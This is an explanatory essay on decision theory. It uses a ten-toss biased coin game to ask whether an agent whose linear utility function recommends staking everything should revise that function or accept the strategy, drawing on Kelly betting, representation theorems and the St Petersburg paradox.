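# Should a utility function be revised to fit a strategy? Preferences, probabilities and consistency across decisions

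## Preferences, utility functions and a betting strategy that looks wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is expected utility theory. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds the products, then takes the option with the largest total. The numbers represent what the agent wants, and under the theory they are almost entirely up to the agent.

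This freedom means an agent can choose numbers that each look sensible, work out which option has the largest total, and find that it would never take that option. The numbers may be a poor description of what it wants, its reluctance may be a mistake, or it may have been wrong to look for the largest total. Each of these conclusions has defenders, and they disagree even about a simple betting game.

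### A coin, ten tosses and $100

Suppose an agent has $100 and no other wealth. Someone offers it ten successive bets on a coin that it knows lands heads with probability 0.6. Before each toss, the agent can stake any share of its current money on heads. The bets pay even money, so the agent gains the amount of its stake if the coin lands heads and loses the stake if it lands tails. After the tenth toss, the agent keeps whatever is left.

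Decision theorists divide such a problem into states, outcomes and acts, a division that Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, credits to the statistician Leonard Savage, who set it out in 1954. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may be unsure of. A single toss has two states, heads and tails; the whole game has 1,024, one for each possible sequence of ten. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect it cares about. An act is an option, treated as an assignment of an outcome to each state. For one toss, three of the available acts look like this:

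| Act | Heads (probability 0.6) | Tails (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stake nothing | $100 | $100 |
| Stake $20 | $120 | $80 |
| Stake $100 | $200 | $0 |

The agent needs a strategy for the ten tosses, a rule that determines what it does in every situation it may meet. "Stake a fifth of current wealth every time" is a strategy, and so is "stake $10 until the first loss, then stop". A strategy assigns an outcome, the agent's final wealth, to each of the 1,024 states, which are the possible sequences of heads and tails. The agent can therefore compare whole strategies just as it compares acts.

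The description of an outcome must include everything the agent cares about. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, by which a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome without it. A gambler who would be ashamed to lose the last dollar cares about more than dollars, so a table that lists only dollars leaves something out. In the game here, the agent cares only about its final wealth.

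A preference is an agent's ranking of two options, but what such a ranking consists of is disputed. Many economists treat preferences as patterns of choice, so preferring one option means picking it when the other is available. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Probability is also interpreted in different ways, as a known chance or as the agent's degree of belief, but the two agree for this coin.

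A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that, combined with probabilities, it ranks the agent's options. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Utilities must do more than put the outcomes in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The relative sizes of the gaps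 between the utilities are therefore also part of the description of the walker's preferences, and most of what follows depends on them.

### Linear utility and the all-in strategy

The most obvious utility function for money is linear. Each additional dollar adds the same amount of utility, so the option with the highest expected utility is also the one with the highest expected wealth.

With one toss to play, an agent with wealth w that stakes b will have w + b with probability 0.6 and w − b with probability 0.4, for an average of w + 0.2b. The average rises with b, so the agent stakes everything and expects 1.2w. If it does this at all ten tosses, its expected final wealth is $100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $619, and no other strategy has an expectation as high. But the agent has only a 0.6¹⁰ chance, about 0.6%, of getting ten heads in a row and ending with $102,400, and a 99.4% chance of ending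 with nothing.

Almost everyone who works through this case finds it disturbing. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* considers a more favourable coin, which wins two times in three, over 20 days. Staking everything each day multiplies the gambler's expected fortune by 315 but bankrupts the gambler with probability 0.9997. "This is silly," Ferguson writes, since the game is favourable and the player controls the stakes.

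In *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, a dialogue with two other people, Baker concludes that an agent with linear utility should go all in on a toss even when more tosses are coming. He starts with the natural view that such an agent should go all in on a single toss but, over a series, bet modestly at first and heavily towards the end, because early losses shrink all the later bets. He changes his mind when he tries to prove this and finds the opposite.

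The proof uses backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. At the tenth toss the agent stakes everything it has, for the reason already given, and each dollar becomes $1.20 on average, however many dollars there are. At the ninth toss it therefore aims to maximise 1.2 times its expected wealth after that toss. The factor of 1.2 does not change which stake is best, so the agent stakes everything again. The same reasoning applies to the eighth toss, with a factor of 1.44, and so on back to the first. Baker was right that an early loss shrinks the later bets, but an early win enlarges them in proportion, and wins are more likely.

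*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, an online essay on the same dispute, reaches the result more directly. When the agent stakes the same share each time, its final wealth is its starting wealth multiplied by ten independent factors. The expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations, so expected final wealth is highest when the expectation of each factor is highest. An agent with linear utility would therefore stake everything even if its chance of winning each toss were only 51%. An agent that refuses to stake everything over ten tosses cannot have linear utility, even for a single toss.

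This argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent knows the odds. Ferguson describes a gambler who does not know a coin's bias and initially considers every value equally likely. The first toss is then an even bet with no expected gain, yet a gambler with linear utility and two tosses ahead should stake everything on it. A win raises the probability of winning the next toss to two thirds, so each dollar is worth more after a win than after a loss. Starting with one dollar, the gambler can expect $1.33 after two tosses by staking it all on the first, compared with $1.17 by waiting until the second to bet.

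The other condition is the shape of the utility function. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* gives the example of a traveller who needs $5 for the bus and cares about nothing else, so $5 or more has utility 1 and anything less has utility 0. On its own, $2.50 is useless to this traveller, but it has an expected utility of 0.5 if a fair double-or-nothing bet is about to be offered. Later opportunities can therefore change the value of present money, but with linear utility and known, independent odds, they only multiply it by a constant.

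### Logarithmic utility and the 20% stake

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a dollar matters less to an agent the more dollars it has. His example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, even though the odds and prizes are the same for both. Logarithmic utility is a simple way to capture this. It rises by the same amount with each doubling of wealth, so going from $50 to $100 counts as much as going from $100 to $200.

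Let the agent stake a share f of its wealth on one toss. With probability 0.6 its wealth grows by a factor of 1 + f, and with probability 0.4 it shrinks to a fraction 1 − f. The expected change in the natural logarithm of its wealth is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The best f is the one at which the slope of this expression, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero. That gives 0.6(1 − f) = 0.4(1 + f), so f = 0.2. The agent stakes a fifth of its wealth, which is $20 at first, then $24 after a win or $16 after a loss. For any even-money bet with a probability of winning p above one half, the same steps give f = 2p − 1, which is called the Kelly fraction.

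The length of the game makes no difference here either. The logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of starting wealth plus a separate term for each toss, so the agent can maximise each term by itself. Ferguson proves that this still holds when the odds change from toss to toss and the gambler learns as the game goes on. An agent with logarithmic utility and one with linear utility therefore both bet on each toss as though it were the last, but they measure gains differently.

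The table compares five strategies, each of which stakes the same share of wealth at all ten tosses.

| Share staked | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 37% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 37% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | 62% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | 99.4% |

Expected wealth rises all the way down the table, while median wealth peaks at the Kelly fraction. An agent with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between the ten-toss game and a certain $122. Few people would call the 20% strategy absurd, although it loses money more than a third of the time and leaves the agent with about $11 in the worst case, ten tails.

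The gap between expected and median wealth is much larger in longer games. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) considers 300 tosses of the same coin, starting with $25. A player who stakes a cautious 20% each time has an expected final wealth of $3,220,637 and a median of $10,504. Nearly all of the expectation comes from improbable runs of luck.

Haghani and Dewey also had 61 people play the game for real money. The subjects, mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms, each received $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with the stated 60% bias. They could keep their balance up to a ceiling, which turned out to be $250. Eighteen staked everything on one toss, and 28% of the subjects went bust. Only 21% reached the ceiling, though in simulations a player who steadily staked between 10% and 20% of their balance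 reached it about 95% of the time.

Those eighteen should not be seen as maximisers of expected money, because the ceiling cuts off the rare enormous prizes that make the all-in strategy attractive under linear utility. A player who stakes everything each time needs four heads in a row to get from $25 to $250, which happens 13% of the time, so even someone who cared only about the average payout should have played the steady game. Two thirds of the subjects also bet on tails at some point. The results are little evidence of what the players wanted, but they are some reason to distrust untutored reactions to repeated bets, including the reaction that a strategy looks absurd.

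The Kelly fraction is named after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) derived it without a utility function, by asking which fixed share of a gambler's capital to stake for the fastest growth over an endless series of bets. He granted that staking everything maximises expected capital, but thought this "little comfort" to a gambler who would almost certainly be broke. He also wrote that if the game were to stop after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke against possessing a fortune. A game of ten tosses does stop, so on Kelly's own account his growth argument does not determine the right stake, which still depends on what the money is worth to the agent.

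### What the representation theorems assume and deliver

Both calculations started with a utility function and derived the choice from it. The best-known arguments for expected utility theory instead start with the agent's preferences and derive a utility function from them. They rely on representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

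The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published such a theorem in 1944. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Every strategy for the ten-toss game produces a lottery. The all-in strategy, for example, gives a 0.6% chance of $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of nothing. The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), that its rankings never run in a circle (transitivity), and that they satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

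Under the independence axiom, a preference between two lotteries doesn't change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. Suppose the agent would rather keep $100 than stake it all on one toss with a 60% chance of doubling it. If a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets this choice or gets nothing, the options become a 50% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of $200. By independence, the agent must still prefer the chance of $100. The rationale is that both options include the same added chance of nothing, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

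Given these four assumptions, the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. The proof also suggests how to find that function. We set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $200 at 1, then find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a certain $100 and a lottery that pays $200 with probability p and $0 otherwise. The utility of $100 is p. Under linear utility, p would be 0.5. If p is 0.75, the agent will decline to stake its whole $100 on a coin that wins only 60% of the time.

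The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the agent had started from 1 and 5, the utility of $100 would have been 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5, and every ranking of lotteries would have been the same. The theorem fixes the utility function except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale. With linear utility, the step from $100 to $200 is worth as much as the step from $200 to $300, while with logarithmic utility it is worth as much as the step from $200 to $400, so no change of scale or zero point can turn one function into the other. An agent that replaces linear with logarithmic utility has therefore changed or corrected the description of what it wants.

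Logarithmic utility, taken literally, violates the theorem's continuity axiom. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent would refuse any gamble with the slightest chance of leaving it with nothing, however large the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defends the axiom by pointing out that people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, at some tiny risk of being killed. Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* suggests counting as wealth some reserve that the agent never gambles, such as its capacity to earn, so that the lowest possible utility is very low but finite. This also changes how much the agent should bet. On a single toss, someone with $100 to bet and another $400 safely put away who maximises the logarithm of total wealth should stake 20% of $500, which is the entire $100.

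Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, while Savage's 1954 theorem derives them along with the utilities. From a rich enough set of an agent's rankings of acts, Savage derives a utility function, again unique up to scale and zero point, and a single probability function over the states. If the agent would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, Savage infers that it thinks heads more likely. This inference assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Without that assumption, several pairings of probabilities and utilities can fit the same choices.

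Savage uses the sure-thing principle in place of independence. Under this principle, states in which two acts give the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage, 2012), a chapter that goes back to his 1954 book, introduces it with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing which. In the coin game, the principle applies to any two strategies that treat an opening tails alike and differ only after an opening heads. The agent can choose between them by looking at the sequences that begin with heads. If both strategies then change in the same way for an opening tails, the agent's preference should stay the same.

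Savage's stronger result requires a stronger assumption about what the agent can rank. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that yield the same outcome in every state. In the coin game, it must rank an act that leaves it with $102,400 even after ten tails, although no strategy in the game can do that. Critics since the 1960s have complained that many of Savage's acts are impossible, and that it is odd to make rationality depend on an agent's attitude to them.

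Neither theorem limits what an agent may want. As Thoma explains, expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but doesn't restrict the agent's ends. Those ends need not be selfish or wise. An agent that ranks strategies by expected dollars, and so puts the all-in strategy at the top, satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So does an agent that ranks them by the expected logarithm of wealth plus a reserve. The theorems therefore don't determine which of these rankings the agent with $100 has.

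The theorems also leave open what a utility is. Thoma distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists hold that utilities only summarise preferences and explain nothing beyond them, so it makes no sense to ask what an agent's utilities are apart from what it prefers. Realists hold that utilities measure something that exists apart from choices, such as how strongly the agent desires each outcome, and can therefore justify those choices. Several philosophers have pointed out that showing that an agent can be represented as having a utility function does not show that it has one.

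### Three responses to the all-in strategy

Linear utility commits the agent to staking everything ten times, which it does not want to do. It can respond by revising its utility function. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that expected utility maximisation works perfectly well over repeated bets, and that "the culprit is the utility function". On this view, a person who finds the 20% stake sensible and the all-in strategy crazy has learned that their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. The essay points out that in the theorems, preferences come first and the numbers are derived from them. It therefore describes going straight from caring about money to maximising expected money as "putting the cart before the horse".

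The agent can also accept the strategy. The same essay concedes that linear utility could correctly describe someone's preferences. Such an agent gives up 99.4% of the possibilities for the sake of the rest, and by its own standards it gains. If its aims really are linear in money, the strategy may feel absurd only out of habit from ordinary life, where the first dollars matter most, and the agent should disregard that feeling as it would an optical illusion.

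The remaining option is to keep the judgement about the strategy and change the rule, as Kelly did. His gambler maximises the expected logarithm of capital at every bet because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. Kelly says this reason has "nothing to do with" the value the gambler attaches to money. Phil, another speaker in Baker's dialogue, recommends that people either stop pretending to have a utility function or stop talking about Kelly. In the ten-toss game, the disagreement is only about reasons, because Kelly's rule and logarithmic utility give the same stakes.

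Other rules do depart from expected utility, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that preferences no utility function represents must violate at least one of the four axioms. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries by median wealth prefers a 60% chance of $200 to a certain $100, because the median of the gamble is $200. If both options are given the same 30% chance of paying nothing, the gamble becomes a 42% chance of $200, with a median of zero, while the safe option becomes a 70% chance of $100, with a median of $100. The agent now prefers the safe option, which violates the independence axiom.

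## The case for revising the utility function

If expected utility theory is right, an agent that claims to have linear utility but declines to stake everything has contradicted itself. Constructivists think the agent should obviously give up the claim to linear utility. If utilities only summarise preferences, a function that ranks the all-in strategy highest was never the utility function of an agent that declines it.

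### Preferences before numbers

Thoma counts Savage and the philosophers James Dreier and David Velleman among the constructivists. For them, "maximise your expected utility" is odd advice, because an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms already follows it by acting on those preferences, and an agent whose preferences violate them has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists therefore usually take the advice to mean that an agent should have preferences that satisfy the axioms. One reason to do so, according to Velleman, is that such an agent is easier to understand, both for other people and for itself.

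Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) warns against saying that someone prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. The preference comes first, and A gets the higher number because the person prefers it. Ken Binmore's *Rational Decisions* calls this mistake the "causal utility fallacy". An agent that persuades itself to go all in because the expected utility is higher commits the fallacy, since it treats a number that should record its preference as a reason to override that preference.

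In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski blames the agent for treating dollars as utility before asking which gambles it preferred. We can set out the case for revision as an argument:

1. A utility function is an agent's own only if its expected values rank options in the order in which the agent prefers them.
2. Linear utility ranks the all-in strategy above the 20% strategy.
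3. The agent, knowing what each strategy leads to, prefers the 20% strategy.
4. Therefore, linear utility is not the agent's utility function.

The second premise is arithmetic. The conclusion rules out linear utility, but to show that the agent has some other utility function, constructivists must also assume that its preferences satisfy the axioms. Someone who would rather change the decision rule can reject that assumption.

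Realists will reject the first premise, because they think a person could value every dollar equally without having the preferences that this implies, but they can reach a similar conclusion another way. Lara Buchak, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, distinguishes the view that preferences define a utility function from the view that they only help us discover it. On the discovery view, the agent's preference for the 20% strategy is evidence about how much it values money, and must be weighed against other evidence, such as the agent's sincere report that it values every dollar equally. That report is weak evidence if the agent has never asked itself whether $100 matters as much on top of $102,300 as on top of nothing. Buchak also doubts that people can find their precise utilities by introspection.

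### Inferring utility from a stake

If preferences are evidence of utility, we can work backwards in the coin game and infer the utility function from the stake. This is easier if we consider only power functions of wealth, for which the value of an extra dollar at wealth w is proportional to 1/wʳ for some fixed r. If r is 0, every dollar is worth the same and utility is linear. If r is 1, utility is logarithmic, and larger values of r mean more caution.

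At the best stake f, a slightly larger bet would gain as much from heads as it would lose from tails. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, this means

0.6/(1 + f)ʳ = 0.4/(1 − f)ʳ, or ((1 + f)/(1 − f))ʳ = 1.5.

An agent that stakes 20% has a ratio of 1.2/0.8, which is 1.5, so r is 1 and its utility is logarithmic. For an agent that stakes 10%, the ratio is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. We have to square this to get roughly 1.5, so r is about 2. An extra dollar is then worth 1/w², which is the slope of u(w) = −1/w. The negative sign doesn't matter because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

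| Share staked at every toss | Implied utility function | Certain wealth as good as an even chance of $50 or $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | w | $125 |
| 38% | √w | $112.50 |
| 20% | ln w | $100 |
| 10% | −1/w | $80 |

The last column can be used to check the inference. Someone who stakes 20% in the coin game should be indifferent between keeping $100 and taking an even chance of halving or doubling it. If they aren't, logarithmic utility doesn't describe them correctly, even if it fits their stakes well.

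The argument depends heavily on the restriction to power functions. A single stake of $20 out of $100 shows only that an extra dollar is worth one and a half times as much to the agent at $80 as at $120, and curves of many shapes have that property. But the agent in the coin game stakes the same share of its money however much it has and however many tosses remain. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* reports that the economist Jan Mossin proved that only logarithmic and power functions let an investor treat each decision as though it were the last, so the restriction is reasonable for this agent.

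From the appeal of the Kelly strategy, the essay infers only that people's utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. This evidence can't support anything more precise than "approximately logarithmic", because few people have a feeling for the difference between a 15% stake, which implies an r of about 1.3, and a 25% stake, which implies an r of about 0.8.

Someone may also like Kelly's strategy because of how their wealth would rank against other people's, a reason unrelated to logarithms. The essay mentions that no rival strategy can beat Kelly's more than half the time, and that people enjoy being the richest person they know. For someone who cares about rank as well as wealth, a table of outcomes that lists only dollars is incomplete.

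The essay expresses less confidence in the arguments for Kelly at its end than at its start, and it rests the case for logarithmic utility on "other grounds", citing research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers on economic growth and subjective well-being. That research is useful to a realist who thinks utility measures something like satisfaction, but much less useful to a constructivist, because reported life satisfaction is not a preference between gambles.

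### Correcting a description or changing a desire

When the agent replaces w with ln w, it may be correcting a bad description of what it always wanted, or its desires may have changed. The new function is the same in both cases, so we have to look at the agent's earlier choices to tell which happened. If it always paid more for insurance than its expected losses and turned down slightly favourable bets for large sums, it never had linear utility. If it used to stake everything on any favourable bet and began to want security only after going broke, its desires have changed.

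How the agent should judge its past bets depends on whether it has corrected its utility formula or changed its desires. After a correction, it should regard any all-in bets it made because of the old formula as mistakes by its own standards at the time. After a change of desire, it can regret losing the money but has no reason to think it chose badly.

The argument for revision supports only correcting a mistaken utility function. It is no objection to the desires of someone who really does prefer the all-in strategy, and such a person would not welcome logarithmic tastes, which would cut their expected final wealth from $619 to $148. Buchak points out that if an agent can decide to alter its desires, it has more than one way to meet the requirement that it maximise the expectation of some utility function. If reason cannot change desires, as Hume thought, the agent can only change its preferences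 over strategies to fit them.

The agent may also have had no preference between the strategies until it compared them. Thoma gives the example of someone who has lived in Germany all their life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming, because the question has never come up. If a preference is a disposition to choose, this person may already have one, but if it is a judgement, they don't yet have one for a utility function to describe correctly or incorrectly. An agent that meets the ten-toss game for the first time may be in the same position. If so, "revision" is a misleading word, because the agent has extended its preferences to a new case, and its linear function was a guess about how they would extend.

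### The St Petersburg game

Utility itself entered the theory of gambling as a revision of this kind. Writing to Fermat in 1654, Pascal valued a gamble at its expected payout. Nicolas Bernoulli later described a game in which this rule looks absurd. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected prize is infinite. Anyone who maximises expected money should therefore give up everything they own to play, even though the prize is $4 or less three times in four.

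Daniel Bernoulli and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer each proposed that gamblers should maximise expected utility instead. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, someone with $100 should pay at most about $7.80 to play, and a millionaire about $21.

A defender of expected money could instead have corrected the description of the game and left the utility function alone. The absurdity came partly from assuming unlimited prizes, which no casino can pay. If this one has $1 billion, the expected prize is only about $31. But a logarithmic utility function also accounts for how much money the gambler already has, and it explains the common preference, mentioned by Buchak, for $100 over an even chance of $50 or $150.

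In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the original problem returns under logarithmic utility if the prizes grow fast enough. Bernoulli's prizes doubled with each toss, but we can choose prizes whose logarithms double instead. The prize is then $7.39 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $54.60 on the second, $2,981 on the third, about $8.9 million on the fourth and about $79 trillion on the fifth. Each possible toss adds 1 to the expected logarithm of the prize, which is therefore infinite. A millionaire with logarithmic utility should pay the whole million for a ticket, despite a three in four chance of ending up with less than $55.

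Switching to the logarithm of the logarithm would not solve the problem either, because the prizes could be made to grow even faster. The same construction works against any utility function that rises without limit, since some prize will have a utility of at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. To block every such game, the reviser needs a bounded function, one that never exceeds a fixed limit, however large the prize.

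The axioms give a separate reason for a ceiling on utility if the agent ranks games with infinitely many possible prizes. Suppose Menger's game has infinite expected utility. Then so does any chance of playing it, however small. Continuity requires some mixture of the game and an outcome worse than $100 to be exactly as good as a certain $100, but every mixture that includes a chance of the game is infinitely better. Buchak notes that Savage also had to bound utility when he extended his theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. An agent can avoid the ceiling by declining to rank such games, but it gives up completeness.

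Boundedness has consequences that the agent may not like either. Take the function w/(w + $1,000,000), which approaches 1 as wealth grows. Someone with $99 million has a utility of 0.99 and should refuse any gamble with a 2% chance of losing everything, no matter what the other 98% offers. That seems reasonable, but at $99 billion the same person should refuse even a one in 50,000 chance of losing everything, whatever the prize, which is harder to accept. With any bounded function, for any risk of losing everything, however small, there is some level of wealth at which no prize justifies taking it. The reviser also has to settle where that level should be by asking what the agent prefers.

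This barely changes the stakes in the ten-toss game. A function can follow the logarithm closely up to billions of dollars and flatten out above that. But it means that someone who inferred logarithmic utility from $20 bets had no evidence about billions, and shouldn't have extended the curve that far.

### Learning from a clash or patching over it

Someone who has gone from w to ln w and then to a function with an upper bound may seem ready to change the function whenever they dislike the answer. We can test this by checking whether the new function also gives the right answers for choices other than the one that prompted the change.

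Logarithmic utility does reasonably well by this standard. *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory* offered people either $250,000 for certain or a 10% chance of $10 million. Over 85% took the $250,000, although the gamble has four times the expected payout, and the writer concluded that expected utility theory doesn't work for one-off choices. Commenters replied that the writer had confused expected utility with expected dollars. With logarithmic utility, anyone who owns less than about $870,000 should take the certain sum. This is close to the writer's own remark that they would choose the gamble only if they could pass up $250,000.

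A revision can also fail the test. Suppose a cautious gambler always stakes half the Kelly fraction. On the 60% coin this is 10%, so we infer u(w) = −1/w. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, that function implies a stake of 63%. The gambler stakes 45%, which would need a function close to −1/w². No single power function fits both stakes, so either the inference from the first coin was wrong or the gambler's preferences violate the axioms. Revising the utility function therefore can't accommodate all behaviour as long as outcomes are amounts of money. *Localism in decision theory* reports Buchak's complaint that, with richer descriptions of outcomes, any behaviour will fit some utility function.

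Critics also question how much guidance the standard approach gives. *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes the philosopher Martin Peterson on a forty-year-old woman who wants advice on whether to divorce her husband. On the standard approach, she must first work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and then check that they are consistent. If they are, she may do as she likes. A *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* describes a similar objection, that a theory cannot restrict what an agent does in a new situation if it treats utility as only a measure of preference and holds that choice reveals preference.

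Constructivists can answer that people are surer of some preferences than of others. A gambler with no view about ten-toss strategies may know that they would be indifferent between $100 and an even chance of $50 or $200. If this holds at other levels of wealth too, their utility is roughly logarithmic and they should stake about 20%. The axioms guide the gambler by extending the preference from the easy case to the hard one, but only while the gambler treats the easy preference as fixed. If the gambler is unwilling to stake 20%, they have two conflicting preferences, and the constructivist needs some way to decide between them.

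Some choices are clearly poor evidence of preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, consider someone who accepts a lower payoff in order to bet that a coin will break its recent streak. This person might have a taste for betting on changes, but it is much more plausible that they believe the other side is due. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) describe someone who picks candidate A's file over candidate B's without reading either, because A's is on top of the pile. An observer would be wrong to infer a preference for A. Similarly, some players in Haghani and Dewey's experiment bet on tails even though they had been told heads was more likely, but this gives us little reason to think they liked tails.

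To set these choices aside, however, we have to assume something about what the person wants that we did not infer from the choices themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people value money equally whichever way a coin lands. A realist can easily justify this, because realists think there is a fact about how much the person values money. A constructivist has to appeal to the person's other preferences and treat the one that fits badly with them as an error. Buchak gives this some support when she says that we try to make sense of a person's preferences as a whole. But how well a preference fits is a matter of degree. If an agent likes linear utility in nearly every choice it has considered and dislikes only the all-in strategy, that dislike might be the error, and the argument for revision loses its third premise.

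Such an agent is looking for what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which its general principles and particular judgements agree because it has adjusted each to the other. The agent can revise any preference in this process, but a preference deserves more weight if the agent understands the options, holds no false beliefs about them, and keeps the preference when someone describes the same options differently.

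The coin game allows a simple check of this last kind. Without mentioning tosses, we can offer the agent a raffle ticket that costs its entire $100 and has a 0.6% chance of paying $102,400. The ticket is the same lottery as the all-in strategy. If the agent still refuses, its reluctance did not come from confusion about repeated bets, and linear utility very probably misdescribes it. If it buys the ticket, its objection to the all-in strategy needs another explanation, and it should hesitate before replacing its utility function.

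## The case for keeping the utility function and changing the choice

Realists about utility, who hold that utilities measure how good each outcome is, can reject the case for revision. On their view, the agent learns its utilities by thinking about the outcomes, and disliking the resulting strategy doesn't change them. The agent should check its numbers and arithmetic and, if both are right, stake the whole $100 despite its reluctance. Savage similarly changed his choices when he found that they violated his axioms.

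Few people find this argument convincing for money, because few believe that an extra dollar does as much good for a millionaire as for a poor person. The argument is much more convincing when the outcomes are lives saved.

### What "not up for grabs" means

*The utility function is not up for grabs*, a wiki entry about a saying on the rationality forum LessWrong, explains that decision theory exists to help agents get what they want and does not determine what they want. An agent that cares about something without limit would gain nothing by adopting a bounded utility function to avoid an awkward conclusion, because it would then pursue something other than what it wants.

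The entry makes an exception for agents whose idea of what they want is inconsistent or mistaken. Demski thinks that people who claim linear utility for money fall under this exception, so the saying is compatible with his argument. The two conflict only when the agent has no evidence of a mistake except that the strategy looks bad.

Contributors disagreed about the saying on the entry's discussion page. In January 2012 a user called DanielLC proposed dropping the "not", arguing that prior probabilities dictate an agent's later probabilities but nothing dictates its utility function. Vladimir Nesov replied that a utility function, like a prior, is part of the statement of the problem and the agent cannot change it. Someone can consistently hold both that rationality does not dictate an agent's ends, which was DanielLC's point, and that an agent cannot choose its ends to suit its conclusions,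 which was Nesov's.

Nesov's position still allows an agent to discover that its utility function has a different shape from the one it assumed, just as mathematicians have discovered a great deal about the prime numbers without changing which numbers are prime. But the agent needs some way to find this out other than noticing which answers it likes.

### Utility as a measure of goodness

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used utilities in a moral argument that depends on their measuring something real. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, as do the preferences of someone judging on behalf of society, and that this judge is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. He proved that the judge must then maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Harsanyi took these utilities to measure how much each outcome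 matters to each person, so he saw the theorem as an argument for maximising total welfare.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not show that social welfare is the sum of individual welfare. If someone is cautious about their own welfare, the function that represents their choices might be the square root of their welfare, and adding up square roots does not give total welfare. Harsanyi's interpretation therefore requires the realist assumption that the utility function measures welfare itself, which the axioms don't supply.

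The philosopher John Broome applies the axioms to the relation of one option being better for a person than another, which can hold whether or not the person prefers it. His view gives less support to the all-in strategy than we might expect. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) reports that Broome thinks it is at best ambiguous how much better one outcome is than another, and that the theory of expected value gives this question a definite meaning. If so, the agent can't first establish that every dollar adds the same amount of goodness and then infer that it should go all in, because a claim about amounts of goodness is already partly a claim about gambles.

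In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues against constructivism on the grounds that preferences alone cannot ground a utility measure, whichever ordinary mental state "preference" refers to. The representation theorems require a ranking of infinitely many options, but a human mind can hold only finitely many preferences. Some decision theorists reply that a rational agent's preferences need only be extendable to a complete ranking. But there are usually many ways to extend them, each with its own utility function, so a constructivist can no longer say that the agent has just one utility function.

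Wedgwood then considers what preferences might be. If they are likings, a reasonable person can have conflicting ones, such as enjoying a friend's wit and disliking the same friend's callousness, and these do not form a ranking. If they are choices, they can depend on what else is available. In an example Wedgwood borrows from Broome, someone considers careers in the army and the church both acceptable and neither better. When a second army post paying $500 more becomes available, the original post is no longer acceptable but the church still is. The person now prefers the church to the original post, although neither has changed, and no fixed pair of utilities can represent this.

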